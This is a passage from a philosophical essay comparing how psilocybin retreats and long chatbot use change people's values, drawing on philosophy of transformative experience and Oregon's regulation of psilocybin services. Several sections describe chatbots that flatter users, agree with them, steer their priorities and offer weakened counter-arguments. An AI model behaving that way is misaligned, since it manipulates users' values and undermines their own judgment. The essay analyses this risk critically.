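We can't reject the argument just because evidence didn't cause the change, since people's values often change in other ways. Parents rarely reason a small child into caring about honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses how love, and the end of love, can change what a person prefers. Love usually does this gradually, like the lawyer's eight months of evenings. A man whose brother dies may stop caring about outdoing his colleagues, though the death taught him nothing about them or his job.

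If a lack of evidence were enough to condemn a value, it would condemn nearly all of most people's values, including the ones they might use to criticise the lawyers. A critic has to show either that the change made the person's life worse or that something was wrong with how it happened.

### What only the changed person knows

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work suggests a reason to trust the later self. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as when someone sees colour for the first time. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes her core preferences. A transformative experience does both, and the new understanding leads to the new preferences. Paul's best-known real-life example is having a first child.

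A first high dose of psilocybin plausibly qualifies. Before the retreat, the lawyer could not know what it would be like to see her family as she did that night. Only her later self has known both outlooks, so it seems the better judge.

Paul is wary of this step. Her main illustration, from *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book, is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that life now has a meaning it never had before, but that a human can't understand why. Paul doubts that you should rely on their word alone, because the bite that taught them what life as a vampire is like also gave them the vampire preferences by which they judge it.

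In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) is more willing to trust people who have been through an experience. She argues that a woman can rationally decide about motherhood by relying on what mothers say. She also discusses the objection that mothers may confuse being glad their children exist with having made a good choice.

Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. That could justify the first lawyer's decision to go to the retreat, but it doesn't show that what she discovered was good. It doesn't help the second lawyer, who opened a chatbot to draft letters and never faced such a choice. *Transformative Choices* distinguishes discrete experiences, such as giving birth, from extended ones, such as living with sight after blindness, and notes that a discrete experience can begin an extended one, as the retreat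 did. The chatbot conversations were extended from the start. They taught the second lawyer less that she couldn't have learned elsewhere than the retreat taught the first, because she already knew what it was like to talk about missing her family.

Both women have since learned what it is like to put family first, but they have not really compared the two lives because neither knows what the promotion would have been like.

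### Glad either way

If the lawyer had taken the job, she might have been just as pleased. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines choices like this in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009). One of her examples is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. Whether she has the baby now or waits, she will love the child she has and be glad of her choice. If being glad afterwards showed that she had chosen rightly, she ought both to have the baby now and to wait.

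Harman rejects the reply that either choice must be fine if the girl would be glad of both, on the grounds that her life will go much better if she waits. Harman explains that attachments change what it is reasonable to prefer. Once a mother loves her child, she has reason not to wish the child away, but she did not have that reason before the child existed. A later preference can therefore be reasonable without showing that the earlier choice was good. After a year of close friendships and evenings with her son, either lawyer has good reason not to wish the year undone, however it began.

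Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in law. One way to evaluate an intervention is to ask whether it leaves people better off by their own judgment. They argue that this test has no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either result.

Howard recounts a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family who told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The son's approval seems sincere, but it does not excuse the father. Howard thinks the father went wrong by considering only one future. She argues that a prediction that someone will be glad can help justify a decision only if we also consider how that person would feel in the other relevant futures. A son with healthy legs would presumably have been horrified to learn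 what his father had planned.

The symmetry objection to endorsement is that if the same person could be moved in either direction and would approve of either result, we can't use her approval to judge which direction was better. Teng's chatbot did move people's judgments in both directions, though nobody asked whether they approved. Psychedelics may also be able to change people in opposite directions. History of Emotions Blog's *Can psychedelics make you a better person?* draws on the scholar Stephan Beyer's account of shamanism in the Upper Amazon, where both healers and sorcerers train with ayahuasca, and people use it to carry out magical attacks as well as to cure them. Western retreats advertise healing and self-discovery, and their guests tend to report just that. If a healer and a sorcerer are both grateful for their training with ayahuasca, we need some other basis for judging which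 of them changed for the better.

Good and bad changes probably seldom lead to approval at exactly the same rate, so later approval can still be some evidence that a change was good. Suppose 200 people's values change, 100 for the better and 100 for the worse, and 90 of the first group and 80 of the second later approve. Of the 170 who approve, 90 changed for the better. Learning that someone approves therefore raises the probability that the change was good only from 50 to about 53 percent.

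Now suppose we count approval only if the person gives it after spending time away from the influence, learning how it worked on her, and hearing a serious case against her new values. Perhaps 80 percent of those who changed for the better would still approve, but only 30 percent of the others.

| Kind of approval | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Chance an approved change is good | Chance a change without approval is good |
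|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple approval | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Approval after time away, disclosure and counter-argument | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. When nearly everyone approves, approval is weaker evidence than its absence. The lawyer's gladness is therefore weak evidence that her change was good, whereas regret would have been a fairly strong warning. The result also depends on how common good changes are. If only one change in five is good, even the stricter kind of approval raises the chance that a change was good to just 40 percent.

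The sum depends on the assumption that a change can be good or bad whether or not the person approves of it. Someone who thinks approval *makes* a change good will reject that assumption, but then has to say that the clown's father treated his son well.

### Counting the earlier self

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to judge a change by the person's own values without relying only on those she holds afterward. In *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), he treats a person as a group of selves at different times, each with its own values, and argues that a decision should serve a weighted average of those values. He applies this to "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to choose one option while leaving the others open.

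In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts a child, he will value life as a parent at 128. Suppose his present self gets three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter. Parenthood then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and staying child-free scores 12. Pettigrew concludes that a nudge to adopt would be legitimate, because parenthood scores higher both before and after the change.

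In his second example, the man values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, so he leans toward adopting. But becoming a parent would lower the value he places on both lives, to 12 for parenthood and 8 for a child-free life. He would want to adopt beforehand, be glad afterward if he had, and regret it if he had not. Yet the weighted average for parenthood is ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, while a child-free life stays at 120. A person can therefore approve of a change both before and after it and still be worse off. The example is also evidence against the principle, which Harman leaves open, that someone should do something if she would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it.

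The same method applies to the lawyer. Say she values a life built around her career at 12 and one built around her family at 8. With the same weights, the change passes if she comes to value family life at more than 24, since ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 24 = 12. But enough later enthusiasm can outweigh almost any earlier objection. An influence that leaves people elated will pass more easily than one that leaves them calmly content, and both a ceremony and a warm chatbot might produce elation. It is also unclear how anyone could check that 24 means the same thing to her earlier and later selves.

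Pettigrew does set limits. A person need not give any weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. Anyone who wants to nudge her must also know how she weighs her different selves or, if she has never decided, have strong evidence of how she would. He admits that this knowledge is "hard to come by", and a retreat guide who interviews a guest for an hour is unlikely to have it. Eight months of chatbot conversations might contain some useful evidence, but the lawyer's recent messages would increasingly reflect values the chatbot had helped to change.

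### How the value came about

Other philosophers look at a value's history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examines people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls their new preferences adaptive. Unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to want different things, a person with adaptive preferences doesn't choose to adjust her wants and may not notice the change. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available again.

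If the firm had passed the lawyer over before she realised at the retreat that she never wanted to be a partner, Elster's account would give her reason to distrust that realisation. But both lawyers turned down a real offer, so partnership was available to them. The second lawyer's new priorities still resemble an adaptive preference in one way, because they formed without her noticing.

On John Christman's theory, as Alfred Mele quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she "did not resist" its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing blocked her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

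The lawyer at the retreat chose to take psilocybin, but Christman's test also covers the hours that followed, when the drug may have made it harder for her to reflect. We would have to ask whether she would have objected if she had watched a recording of the night while sober. The second lawyer paid no attention to the process, so her result depends entirely on whether she would have objected if she had. Suppose a friend had gone through the chat history with her in the second month and pointed out how often the chatbot agreed with her. She passes the test if she would have shrugged, but fails if she would have deleted the app, however happy she is now.

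The answer may depend on when the friend asks. By the seventh month she has already taken on much of the new outlook, and she may find nothing in the replies to resist. A gradual influence can therefore pass the test at every step, even if she would have refused the whole change at the start. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers a related worry, that this kind of reflection seems to require more self-knowledge than most people have.

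Mele thinks history matters even when two people are now exactly alike. In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who has become devoted to her work over many years. Her colleague Beth is more easygoing until their dean has her secretly brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Each would now defend her way of life with the same sincerity and reasons. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to those values and Beth is not. If he is right, no test of a person's present attitudes is enough to show that her values are autonomous, even if it includes time away and counter-arguments, because Ann and Beth would answer identically.

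Neither lawyer is much like Beth, because the first chose the retreat and the second could have stopped talking to the chatbot on any evening. But a value can have a good origin and still depend on something outside the person. According to *Beyond History*, Mele argues that full autonomy also concerns how a person keeps a value and how it influences what she does. If the second lawyer's priorities would weaken after a month without the chatbot's reassurance, her dependence on it is a problem. The first lawyer does not have this problem with psilocybin, because it left her body within a day or so.

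### Working toward a value

Agnes Callard offers a more active picture in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018). She argues that people can't create new values by approving of them. Someone who asks whether one of their own values is worth having already holds it, which biases their judgment in its favor. They could instead ask whether a person without that value should adopt it, but the answer would be about someone whose values differ from theirs.

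Callard thinks people acquire values through what she calls aspiration. An aspirant works toward a value she only partly understands, as a student of music might keep listening to pieces she finds dull because she suspects they have value she can't yet appreciate. She judges her progress by the standards of the person she is trying to become. Parents, teachers and lovers can help, but they usually can't replace her own effort.

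On this view, the months after the retreat matter more than the night of the retreat. If the lawyer makes time for her friends, does it badly at first and gradually learns what they need from her, the new value is largely her own work. The second lawyer can do the same. But a chatbot, unlike psilocybin, could also write her messages to her sister and assure her that she is already a devoted friend. She might then feel that she has changed without having done much of the work.

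Callard's account explains how a change can belong to the person who undergoes it, but people can also work hard at becoming cruel. More generally, a bad value may pass a test based on its history if the person acquired it freely. Such tests can also be too strict. Many adults who love playing the piano resisted their lessons at seven, and would have resisted harder if they had understood how their parents were shaping their tastes.

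Tests based on outcomes have the opposite weakness, because Beth may pass them if she is happier and writes better papers after the brainwashing. So a convincing defence of either lawyer's change needs to cover both how it happened and how her life has gone since.

### Whether the drug helped her see something true

Some defenders of psychedelics say the drugs can improve a person's understanding. They are responding to the journalist Michael Pollan's worry, quoted in VICE's *Do Psychedelics Just Provide Comforting Delusions?*. Pollan asked whether psychedelic therapy was "simply foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying". If patients feel better only because they now believe in an afterlife or a cosmic mind, and those beliefs are false, the treatment works by misleading them.

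The philosopher Chris Letheby replies in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021) that the benefits come mainly from changes in how people see themselves. *How Level Is the 'Cognitive Playing Field'?* (Martin and Sterzer, 2022) summarises his account in two parts. First, as in REBUS, the drug loosens a person's beliefs about herself, which may be enough for her to feel lighter and freer for a few weeks. Second, she discovers other ways of seeing herself and consolidates them afterwards, which Letheby considers necessary for lasting change. She learns that much of what she took to be fixed is only a way of thinking, which can be true even if the universe is entirely physical and there is no afterlife.

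This is a good answer to Pollan's worry, and it fits the lawyer's case well. If she had assumed for twenty years that she was someone who put work first, learning that she could live otherwise was a real discovery.

Martin and Sterzer accept most of Letheby's account but question his claim that psychedelics create a "level cognitive playing field", on which a person can consider all sorts of views of herself. In their view, set and setting make some of those views much more likely than others. They cite studies in which people with clear intentions and a comfortable setting tended to have better experiences. They present their objection mostly as a change of emphasis.

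The criticism is more serious for the question of endorsement. The lawyer can learn that she *can* put her family first without learning that she *should*. Hearing people talk about love and connection at a retreat makes her likely to discover a loving self, but at a retreat for company founders she might have discovered with equal force that she had been hiding from her ambition. Both discoveries could be true, because most people are capable of both lives. Letheby's defence shows that the experience can teach her something about what is possible for her, but the setting may still determine which possibility she chooses.

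A chatbot can also show someone a different way of seeing herself. But if it mostly agrees with her, it will tend to develop the possibilities she raises and neglect the rest.

### What ratings of meaning can show

People often speak highly of their psychedelic experiences. Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave psilocybin to 36 volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic. Fourteen months later, 58 percent still ranked the session among the five most personally meaningful experiences of their lives, according to a follow-up published in 2008.

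This meets part of the stricter standard. Fourteen months is long enough away from the drug, and by then the volunteers knew what they had taken. But they probably did not know that psychedelics might make people more suggestible or make a false idea feel profound. They could also give their ratings without hearing a serious case against what they had come to value.

The question itself is also flawed, because an experience can be meaningful without being good. In the original 2006 report, volunteers compared the session to the birth of a first child or the death of a parent. Few people would want a parent to die, however much the death came to mean to them. A high rating may also reflect the session itself rather than any lasting change. A trial participant quoted by the Oxford Uehiro Centre valued the "diamond sparkling-like colors" at the start of the experience, which someone could treasure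 without changing their priorities.

In the 2006 study, friends, relatives and colleagues also rated the volunteers and reported small positive changes in them. These ratings are a useful check because the raters had not taken the drug. However, the raters may have had their own ideas about what counts as an improvement. For example, a husband and a managing partner could give very different accounts of the same lawyer.

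The evidence from chatbot users is much weaker. Most of the users in Sharma's study who adopted a false belief kept believing it, but within a single conversation they had no time away from the chatbot, no explanation of how it might have influenced them and, in many cases, no opposing view. Continued belief also falls short of endorsement, because a person can keep a belief without thinking about how she got it.

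The lawyer with the chatbot could test her approval more carefully. She could stop using it for two months, then read some of the old conversations alongside an explanation of sycophancy, and ask a colleague who loves the job to make the best case for the job. The lawyer from the retreat could do something similar, with an explanation of suggestibility and false insights. If both still approved, we would have some reason to think well of the changes. The result would not be conclusive, because some people can't defend their good values in an argument, and a lawyer may be able to argue well for a bad one.

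### When the influencer also shapes the approval

In practice, the influence and the later approval may overlap, though the discussion so far has treated the influence as coming first. After turning down the promotion, the second lawyer will probably ask the chatbot whether she did the right thing. It may say that her choice took courage. If she asks for the other side, it can give her a weak version of the case for accepting the promotion and help her rebut it.

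She would experience this as careful reflection, and it might even look like the stricter test. But suppose the chatbot's help raises the share of people whose values changed for the worse who pass that test from 30 to 70 percent. If 80 percent of people whose values changed for the better still pass, a pass raises the chance that a change was good only from 50 to 53 percent, which is no better than simple approval.

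Howard uses a case from the philosopher John Rawls to illustrate the problem with appealing to later approval. A psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that will make her abandon a philosophical belief and later approve of the treatment. He justifies this by saying that she will be glad, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have given her the treatment. Explaining what will cause her approval doesn't justify treating her.

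Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. The patient might develop new values over time and have reasons for them that don't depend on the treatment. Every value has some cause, and a person's upbringing doesn't discredit the values she can now defend. This is a fair reply about shock therapy or psilocybin, which can't supply arguments, but it is less reassuring about a chatbot that can. If the chatbot moved the lawyer toward her new values and also gave her the reasons she now offers for them, those reasons may still be good, but they aren't independent support for the change, and someone else has to check them.

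Human guides can have the same double role, since the facilitator who led the ceremony may also run the integration meetings. But those meetings end, while the lawyer can use the chatbot whenever she has doubts, even when her friends are asleep.

Pettigrew's discussion of governments suggests a further objection. He thinks it would be wrong for a government to nudge people toward ends they would not have chosen, even if they later endorsed those ends. He compares this to party propaganda in schools. The problem is who does the shaping, and he suggests that it may extend to any actor with "very significant power" over a person's life. A chatbot's developer doesn't have a government's power over the lawyer, since she can cancel her subscription. But the developer reaches many people, which makes Pettigrew's worry harder to dismiss.

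One response is to keep chatbots out of such decisions. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. But even the neutral chatbots in Rahman's experiment briefly shifted people's priorities, so having chatbots say nothing about values may not prevent such shifts.

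Developers could also measure the stricter kind of approval and train chatbots to earn more of it. Measuring it occasionally could reveal harmful changes that thumbs-up ratings miss, but training on it would reward anything that helped a change win this approval, including better arguments for bad changes. The developer would then see approval rise without knowing whether users' values had improved or the chatbot had become better at defending its influence.

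## Clinical practice: sessions, consent and undoing a change

Psychedelic practitioners have built most of their safeguards around a single day, when the person takes the drug. They screen people beforehand, watch them while the drug works, and meet them afterwards to discuss what happened. Someone who talks to a chatbot over eight months has no comparable day around which to arrange these safeguards. The safeguards also address panic and high blood pressure more than changes in values.

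### A supervised session

Oregon was the first US state to regulate psilocybin services. Colorado followed in 2022 and New Mexico in 2025, according to *Medical and Psychiatric Consultation for Patients Considering State-Regulated Psilocybin Services*. Oregon's centres don't require a diagnosis, so the first lawyer could have gone to one instead of a retreat.

The lawyer would start with screening. For *Am I a candidate for magic mushrooms?*, researchers phoned licensed Oregon centres in 2025, posing as adults with depression. None of the 15 centres they reached offered the drug immediately without a psychiatric assessment. Clinical trials commonly exclude people who have had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, or whose close relatives have. *Community engagement as a foundation for implementation research*, a protocol for group therapy in New Mexico, also excludes anyone whose blood pressure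 stays above 145/95 on the day. She could pass all these checks without anyone asking how she would feel about losing her ambition.

The next step is preparation. Under the rules that the Oregon Health Authority (2025) amended for 2026, a facilitator must give each client a chance to discuss her intentions and expectations. The meeting can take place by video, and a client who returns to the same centre within a year need not repeat it. Oregon Administrative Code § 333-333-5080 also requires a written plan that covers her risks, the people who can support her and an emergency contact. Trials often allow more time. *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* describes a 2016 trial in which cancer patients, before their first dose, spent an average of 7.9 hours with the staff who would sit with them during the session. They talked partly about what was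 meaningful in their lives, which gave the staff some idea of each person's values before the drug.

*Safety, feasibility, tolerability, and clinical effects of repeated psilocybin dosing*, a protocol for treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes a typical dosing day. Effects build for about an hour and a half, peak over the next two hours and subside by about the fifth hour. The participant lies down with eyeshades and headphones. Facilitators check her blood pressure and ask her to rate her distress from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes at first and every hour later.

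In Oregon, a facilitator must stay where she can see and hear the client, and video monitoring doesn't count. She may hug the client or place a hand on the client's hands, feet or shoulders, but only if the client asks and has agreed in writing beforehand. No other touch is allowed, except help from a support person named in advance. The facilitator must also be "nondirective", supporting the client without steering the client's experience, and the music has to meet the same standard.

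Outsiders can't easily tell whether a facilitator follows this rule. *Efficacy and Safety of the Neuroplastogen TSND-201 for the Treatment of PTSD* reports a trial of a different drug in which the sponsor, with participants' consent, reviewed videos of the sessions to check that staff had stayed nondirective.

Staff usually check that a participant is sober, then send her home with a companion. Integration follows. In the cancer trial, participants met with staff for an average of 1.2 hours the next day and several more times over the following months. In Oregon, integration is optional. About a third of clients there in 2025 came from outside the state, so a facilitator may never see in person how a client's life changes.

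Facilitators also commonly advise people to put off major decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, for some weeks. This protects well against a temporary shift in priorities. If the lawyer's old priorities return within two weeks, she will still have her job. But if the new priorities last, she will use them to make the postponed decision too, as she did when she turned down the promotion after waiting two months.

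### Consent when values may change

Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, separates two purposes of informed consent. It lets a patient authorise treatment, so that nobody treats her without permission, and it helps her choose a treatment that fits her values. Jacobs thinks a well-prepared patient can authorise psychedelic therapy, much as a gambler can agree to roll a die without knowing the prizes. But he thinks she cannot judge whether the therapy fits her values, for the reasons Paul gives about transformative experiences.

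He cites a trial that used psilocybin to help people stop smoking. The participants averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times. They had agreed to the treatment in order to quit, but many of those who succeeded later described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study.

Jacobs also cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, in which 18 percent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said for the worse. He endorses a proposal by the bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti for "enhanced consent", in which patients hear, for instance, that they may become more spiritual whether or not they are spiritual now. Another proposal would let patients talk to former patients. Jacobs would add a warning that the illness they sought treatment for may later seem minor. He considers all this worthwhile but insufficient,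 and suggests replacing the term "informed consent" with something like "reflective commitment".

His second conclusion seems too strong. The lawyer can't know what it will be like to put her family first, but she can understand that a minority of people report changed values and decide whether to take that chance. A novice nun who would regard losing her vocation as a disaster has a good reason to refuse, and she can see this without taking the drug. Disclosure therefore lets people protect the values they would most hate to lose. It helps less when people are unsure how much they want to keep their present priorities, as many are when they book a retreat.

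Oregon's standard consent form omits even this basic warning. The version in Oregon Administrative Code § 333-333-5040 that took effect in January 2025 has 32 statements for the client to initial, on subjects from mushroom allergies to cancellation fees. It lists "altered thought patterns" among side effects that are "usually mild and temporary", but it doesn't mention lasting changes in values or beliefs, or advise clients to delay major decisions. Facilitators can still raise these subjects themselves.

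The form also lists "recovery of repressed memories" as a side effect. That wording implies the memories are real, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

### Handling insights without supplying beliefs

*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* (Timmermann, Watts and Dupuis, 2022) describes a man who took 25 mg of psilocybin in a depression trial. He fought a cruel creature that he took to represent one of his parents, then felt that he was a baby and his mother was smothering him with a pillow. Two months later his depression was in remission and the scene hardly troubled him. By six months the depression had returned, and he was preoccupied with whether his mother had really tried to kill him.

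The team referred him to a specialist for ten integration sessions. He came to think that whether the event had happened was "not the point at all", and that he should ask what the scene meant to him. Timmermann and colleagues recommend this approach when nobody can establish the truth. Their method has three steps:

1. **Accept.** The patient sets aside the question of truth for a while, returns to the scene and lets herself feel the emotions it brings up.
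2. **Connect.** She asks why she might have seen it and what it suggests about what matters to her.
3. **Embody.** If she still wants an answer, she listens to one piece of music while supposing that the event happened and another while supposing that it was symbolic, and notices how each feels. The therapist tells her that this can't show which is true.

The method keeps the therapist from declaring a memory true or false. But it asks a patient to relive a doubtful event as if it were real, which is uncomfortably close to the recovered-memory therapies that Timmermann and colleagues mention as a warning. The second step also encourages her to draw values from a scene that she has agreed not to judge true or false. If the lawyer saw her son crying alone at a school play, she might reasonably conclude that she wants to be there for him, but she might conclude something different if she knew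 she had been in the front row.

In their second example, guides do supply beliefs. The teaching at Takiwasi, an ayahuasca centre in Peru, combines Amazonian shamanism, psychotherapy and Catholicism, and often attributes suffering to demons. Many visitors are anxious and confused after early ceremonies. In group discussions, staff and other guests suggest that parts of the visitors' experiences were demonic, and in later ceremonies people see demons. Some convert or return to Catholicism for protection. Timmermann and colleagues accept that blaming an outside force can help people, but doubt that the visitors fully consented to a religious conversion.

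Much of this influence takes place in conversations before and after the drug. Oregon requires facilitators to be nondirective during preparation, the drug session and integration, but it exempts those who also hold certain health licences and provide health care during preparation or integration. The exemption makes sense because a psychologist treating depression sometimes has to challenge a patient. But it also weakens the protection, since a client whose facilitator was nondirective during the session may still be given opinions the next morning.

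Even guides who try to stay neutral may pass on their expectations. *Ethics in Psychedelic Therapy* quotes researchers who looked back at LSD therapy in the 1950s and 1960s and noted that patients of Freudian therapists tended to report childhood memories, while patients of Jungians reported going beyond the self. Timmermann and colleagues want guides to have had similar experiences so they can respond with "empathic resonance". Such guides may be better at calming a frightened client, but they may also share the client's conviction that the drug reveals truths, so it would be sensible to involve someone who has never taken it.

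### Whether the safeguards work

The best figures on short-term safety come from *Inaugural year of regulated psilocybin services in Oregon* (Yu, Tafur and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, licensed centres served 5,935 clients in 5,375 sessions, with an average dose of about 24 mg. They reported 28 reactions that required emergency services or contact with a medical provider. Seven led to hospital transport according to the text, but the quarterly figures add up to nine, which also fits the paper's overall rates. Either total is fewer than two per 1,000 sessions.

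That is reassuring about the day of the session. But the centres report their own figures, and they count only reactions during sessions. They would not have counted the man who came to believe that his mother had smothered him, because his distress became serious months later. Nor would they count a client who flew home and left her husband, whether the decision was good or bad.

Good preparation can also fail to keep people's hopes realistic. Jacobs notes that three participants in one trial for treatment-resistant depression showed suicidal behaviour, and he thinks disappointment with a much-advertised cure might have contributed. In *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences*, practitioners describe clients who expected to be transformed, were let down and then didn't fully take part in integration. Disappointed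 clients may therefore be less likely to attend the later meetings, even though they may need them most.

This makes it hard to tell whether integration works by comparing people who attend with people who don't. A fair test would offer participants randomly assigned amounts of integration, then record false memories, regretted decisions and changes in values as well as symptoms. Oregon's records can't replace such a test, because every client has preparation and chooses whether to attend integration.

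### What chatbot use has instead

The lawyer with the chatbot went through none of these steps.

| Step | Supervised psilocybin session | Ordinary chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An appointment made in order to have the experience | An errand, such as drafting a letter |
| Screening | Questions about medical and psychiatric history | Usually little beyond the details needed to open an account |
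| Consent | A discussion and a signed form | Terms of service, accepted once |
| Dose | A number of milligrams, chosen beforehand | No agreed unit |
| Peak | Roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours after the dose | None, or a moment the user recognises only later |
| Observer | A facilitator who has not taken the drug | Often nobody except the chatbot |
| End | The drug wears off and a companion takes her home | She closes the app until the next evening |
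| Integration | Meetings about a known event | Often more conversation with the same chatbot |

The lack of a dose is an important difference from psychedelic sessions, where a facilitator can give a nervous client 10 mg instead of 25. The lawyer could count her hours with the chatbot, but an hour on a contract and an hour on her marriage are unlikely to have the same effect on her values. Kirk and colleagues created something like doses by varying a model's warmth, but ordinary users can't see that setting.

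There is also nobody to compare her before and after. Evans observes that people absorbed in a chatbot can start to talk and think like it, picking up its sentence patterns and punctuation. A sister might notice this in the lawyer's text messages. It would be a crude sign, since people also copy the style of tools that don't affect their values, but it is one of the few visible outside the conversation.

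Most chatbot use, such as asking for a soup recipe, doesn't need a formal session or eight hours of preparation. But a conversation can shift from a practical task to something more personal without anyone pointing it out. *Back from the rabbit hole*, a set of guidelines on integration, advises therapists to tell a client when their meetings have moved from the psychedelic experience to her wider life, so that she can decide whether to continue and on what terms. A chatbot could do the same. In the second month, it might tell the lawyer that she came for help with letters, that they now mostly discuss her marriage, and that it has usually agreed with her.

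That would be closer to consent in long psychotherapy than to consent before taking a drug. Jacobs describes an argument that a therapist can disclose what the treatment involves as it unfolds, while the patient remains free to stop. He doubts that this fully solves the problem, and quotes two writers who compare the effects of psychoanalysis to a religious conversion. Afterwards, they say, the person no longer wants to be different, and "It is too late to go back". The chatbot's notice would therefore be more useful in the second month than in the seventh.

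### Reminders, laws, memory and other people

Evans wants to borrow integration methods from psychedelic practice. These methods suit someone who has just stopped believing that a chatbot chose her for a cosmic mission, because she can look back on a recognisable event. A slow change has no clear end, so the equivalent would be a regular review while the person is still using the chatbot.

Some clinical methods would also need changing. Setting aside whether a memory is true may help when nobody can check it, but the same approach would be a bad way to treat a man who is about to confront a neighbour because a chatbot confirmed his belief that the neighbour was stalking him.

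Companies and lawmakers have so far favoured simpler measures. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. California's SB 243, signed that October, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires that users of any age get similar reminders that they are talking to an AI.

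These rules address deception, self-harm and very long sittings. They would have done little for the lawyer, who is an adult, knows she is talking to software and stops after half an hour. A label alone may not weaken a chatbot's influence either, since it made no measurable difference in the experiments by Boissin's team and by Landes and colleagues.

Breaks may help someone who has been up all night talking to a chatbot. But in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to ask AI for advice even with a day off between conversations. Breaks may therefore not stop small effects from adding up.

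More specific warnings might work better, though the evidence is mixed. They greatly reduced delusional spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but did not reduce a biased writing assistant's influence on real people.

Memory controls are more promising because they change the chatbot's replies. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, giving models a profile of the user made them more agreeable, so switching memory off may make them less agreeable. But deleting the chatbot's memories doesn't change the lawyer's new priorities. She will bring them to the fresh conversation, and the chatbot may soon learn them again.

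An outside check-in comes closest to replacing the facilitator. The lawyer could choose a friend at the start, tell him what she cares about, and ask him every month or two whether she seems different. He can notice changes that she can't, and he doesn't rely on the chatbot's account of her. But not every friend would judge well. Evans describes public figures who came to hold strange beliefs through chatbots, and many of their followers agreed with them. A friend who uses the same chatbot for the same problems may also find nothing odd. A friend who has always wanted her to leave the firm may welcome a change he should question.

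### Undoing a change

A chatbot is much easier to stop than a drug. Under the Oregon Administrative Code, a client can withdraw her consent until the session begins. Once she has swallowed the psilocybin, she has to wait for it to wear off, and the consent form strongly discourages leaving early. The lawyer with the chatbot can close the app mid-sentence, or ask someone else to respond to its last message.

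In both cases, the change can last after the influence stops. The lawyer at the retreat can at least compare herself with who she was when she arrived. The other lawyer changed gradually, so it isn't clear whether undoing the change would mean returning to her priorities in January, March or June.

Her one advantage is that she can reread her old chats if she kept them. The first lawyer has only her memory of her thoughts that night, and the drug may have affected that too. But the chats record only what she typed to a chatbot, often while annoyed with a colleague, so they are an incomplete guide to what she valued.

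Neither lawyer wants to go back. Doctors can treat a delusion whether or not the patient approves of it, as they treated Ms. A's before it returned, but nobody would treat a healthy woman for preferring her family to her firm. So when people keep their new values, that doesn't show they couldn't change back, because they may have no reason to try.

A fair comparison would measure people's values before they took psilocybin or began months of conversation with a chatbot. It would then match people whose values had moved equally far, have them all stop, and ask a randomly chosen half to hear a good case for their old priorities. Several results would be informative:

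- **Values drift back without the chatbot but hold after psilocybin.** The chatbot's influence would be easier to undo, because it needed constant renewal. The opposite result would favour psilocybin.
- **One group moves further after hearing the case for its old priorities.** That group's change would be easier to undo by argument. The earlier Bayesian example suggests that this would be the psilocybin group, but only until their loosened beliefs firm up again.
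- **People who regret the change try to reverse it, and more of them succeed in one group.** This would be the most direct evidence, because it separates being unable to go back from not wanting to.

Researchers could begin by studying how people undo a change. The 5 percent of psilocybin participants who said their values had changed for the worse already have a reason to want their old values back. Following them for a year or two, alongside chatbot users with similar regrets, would show how many recover those values and what helped.
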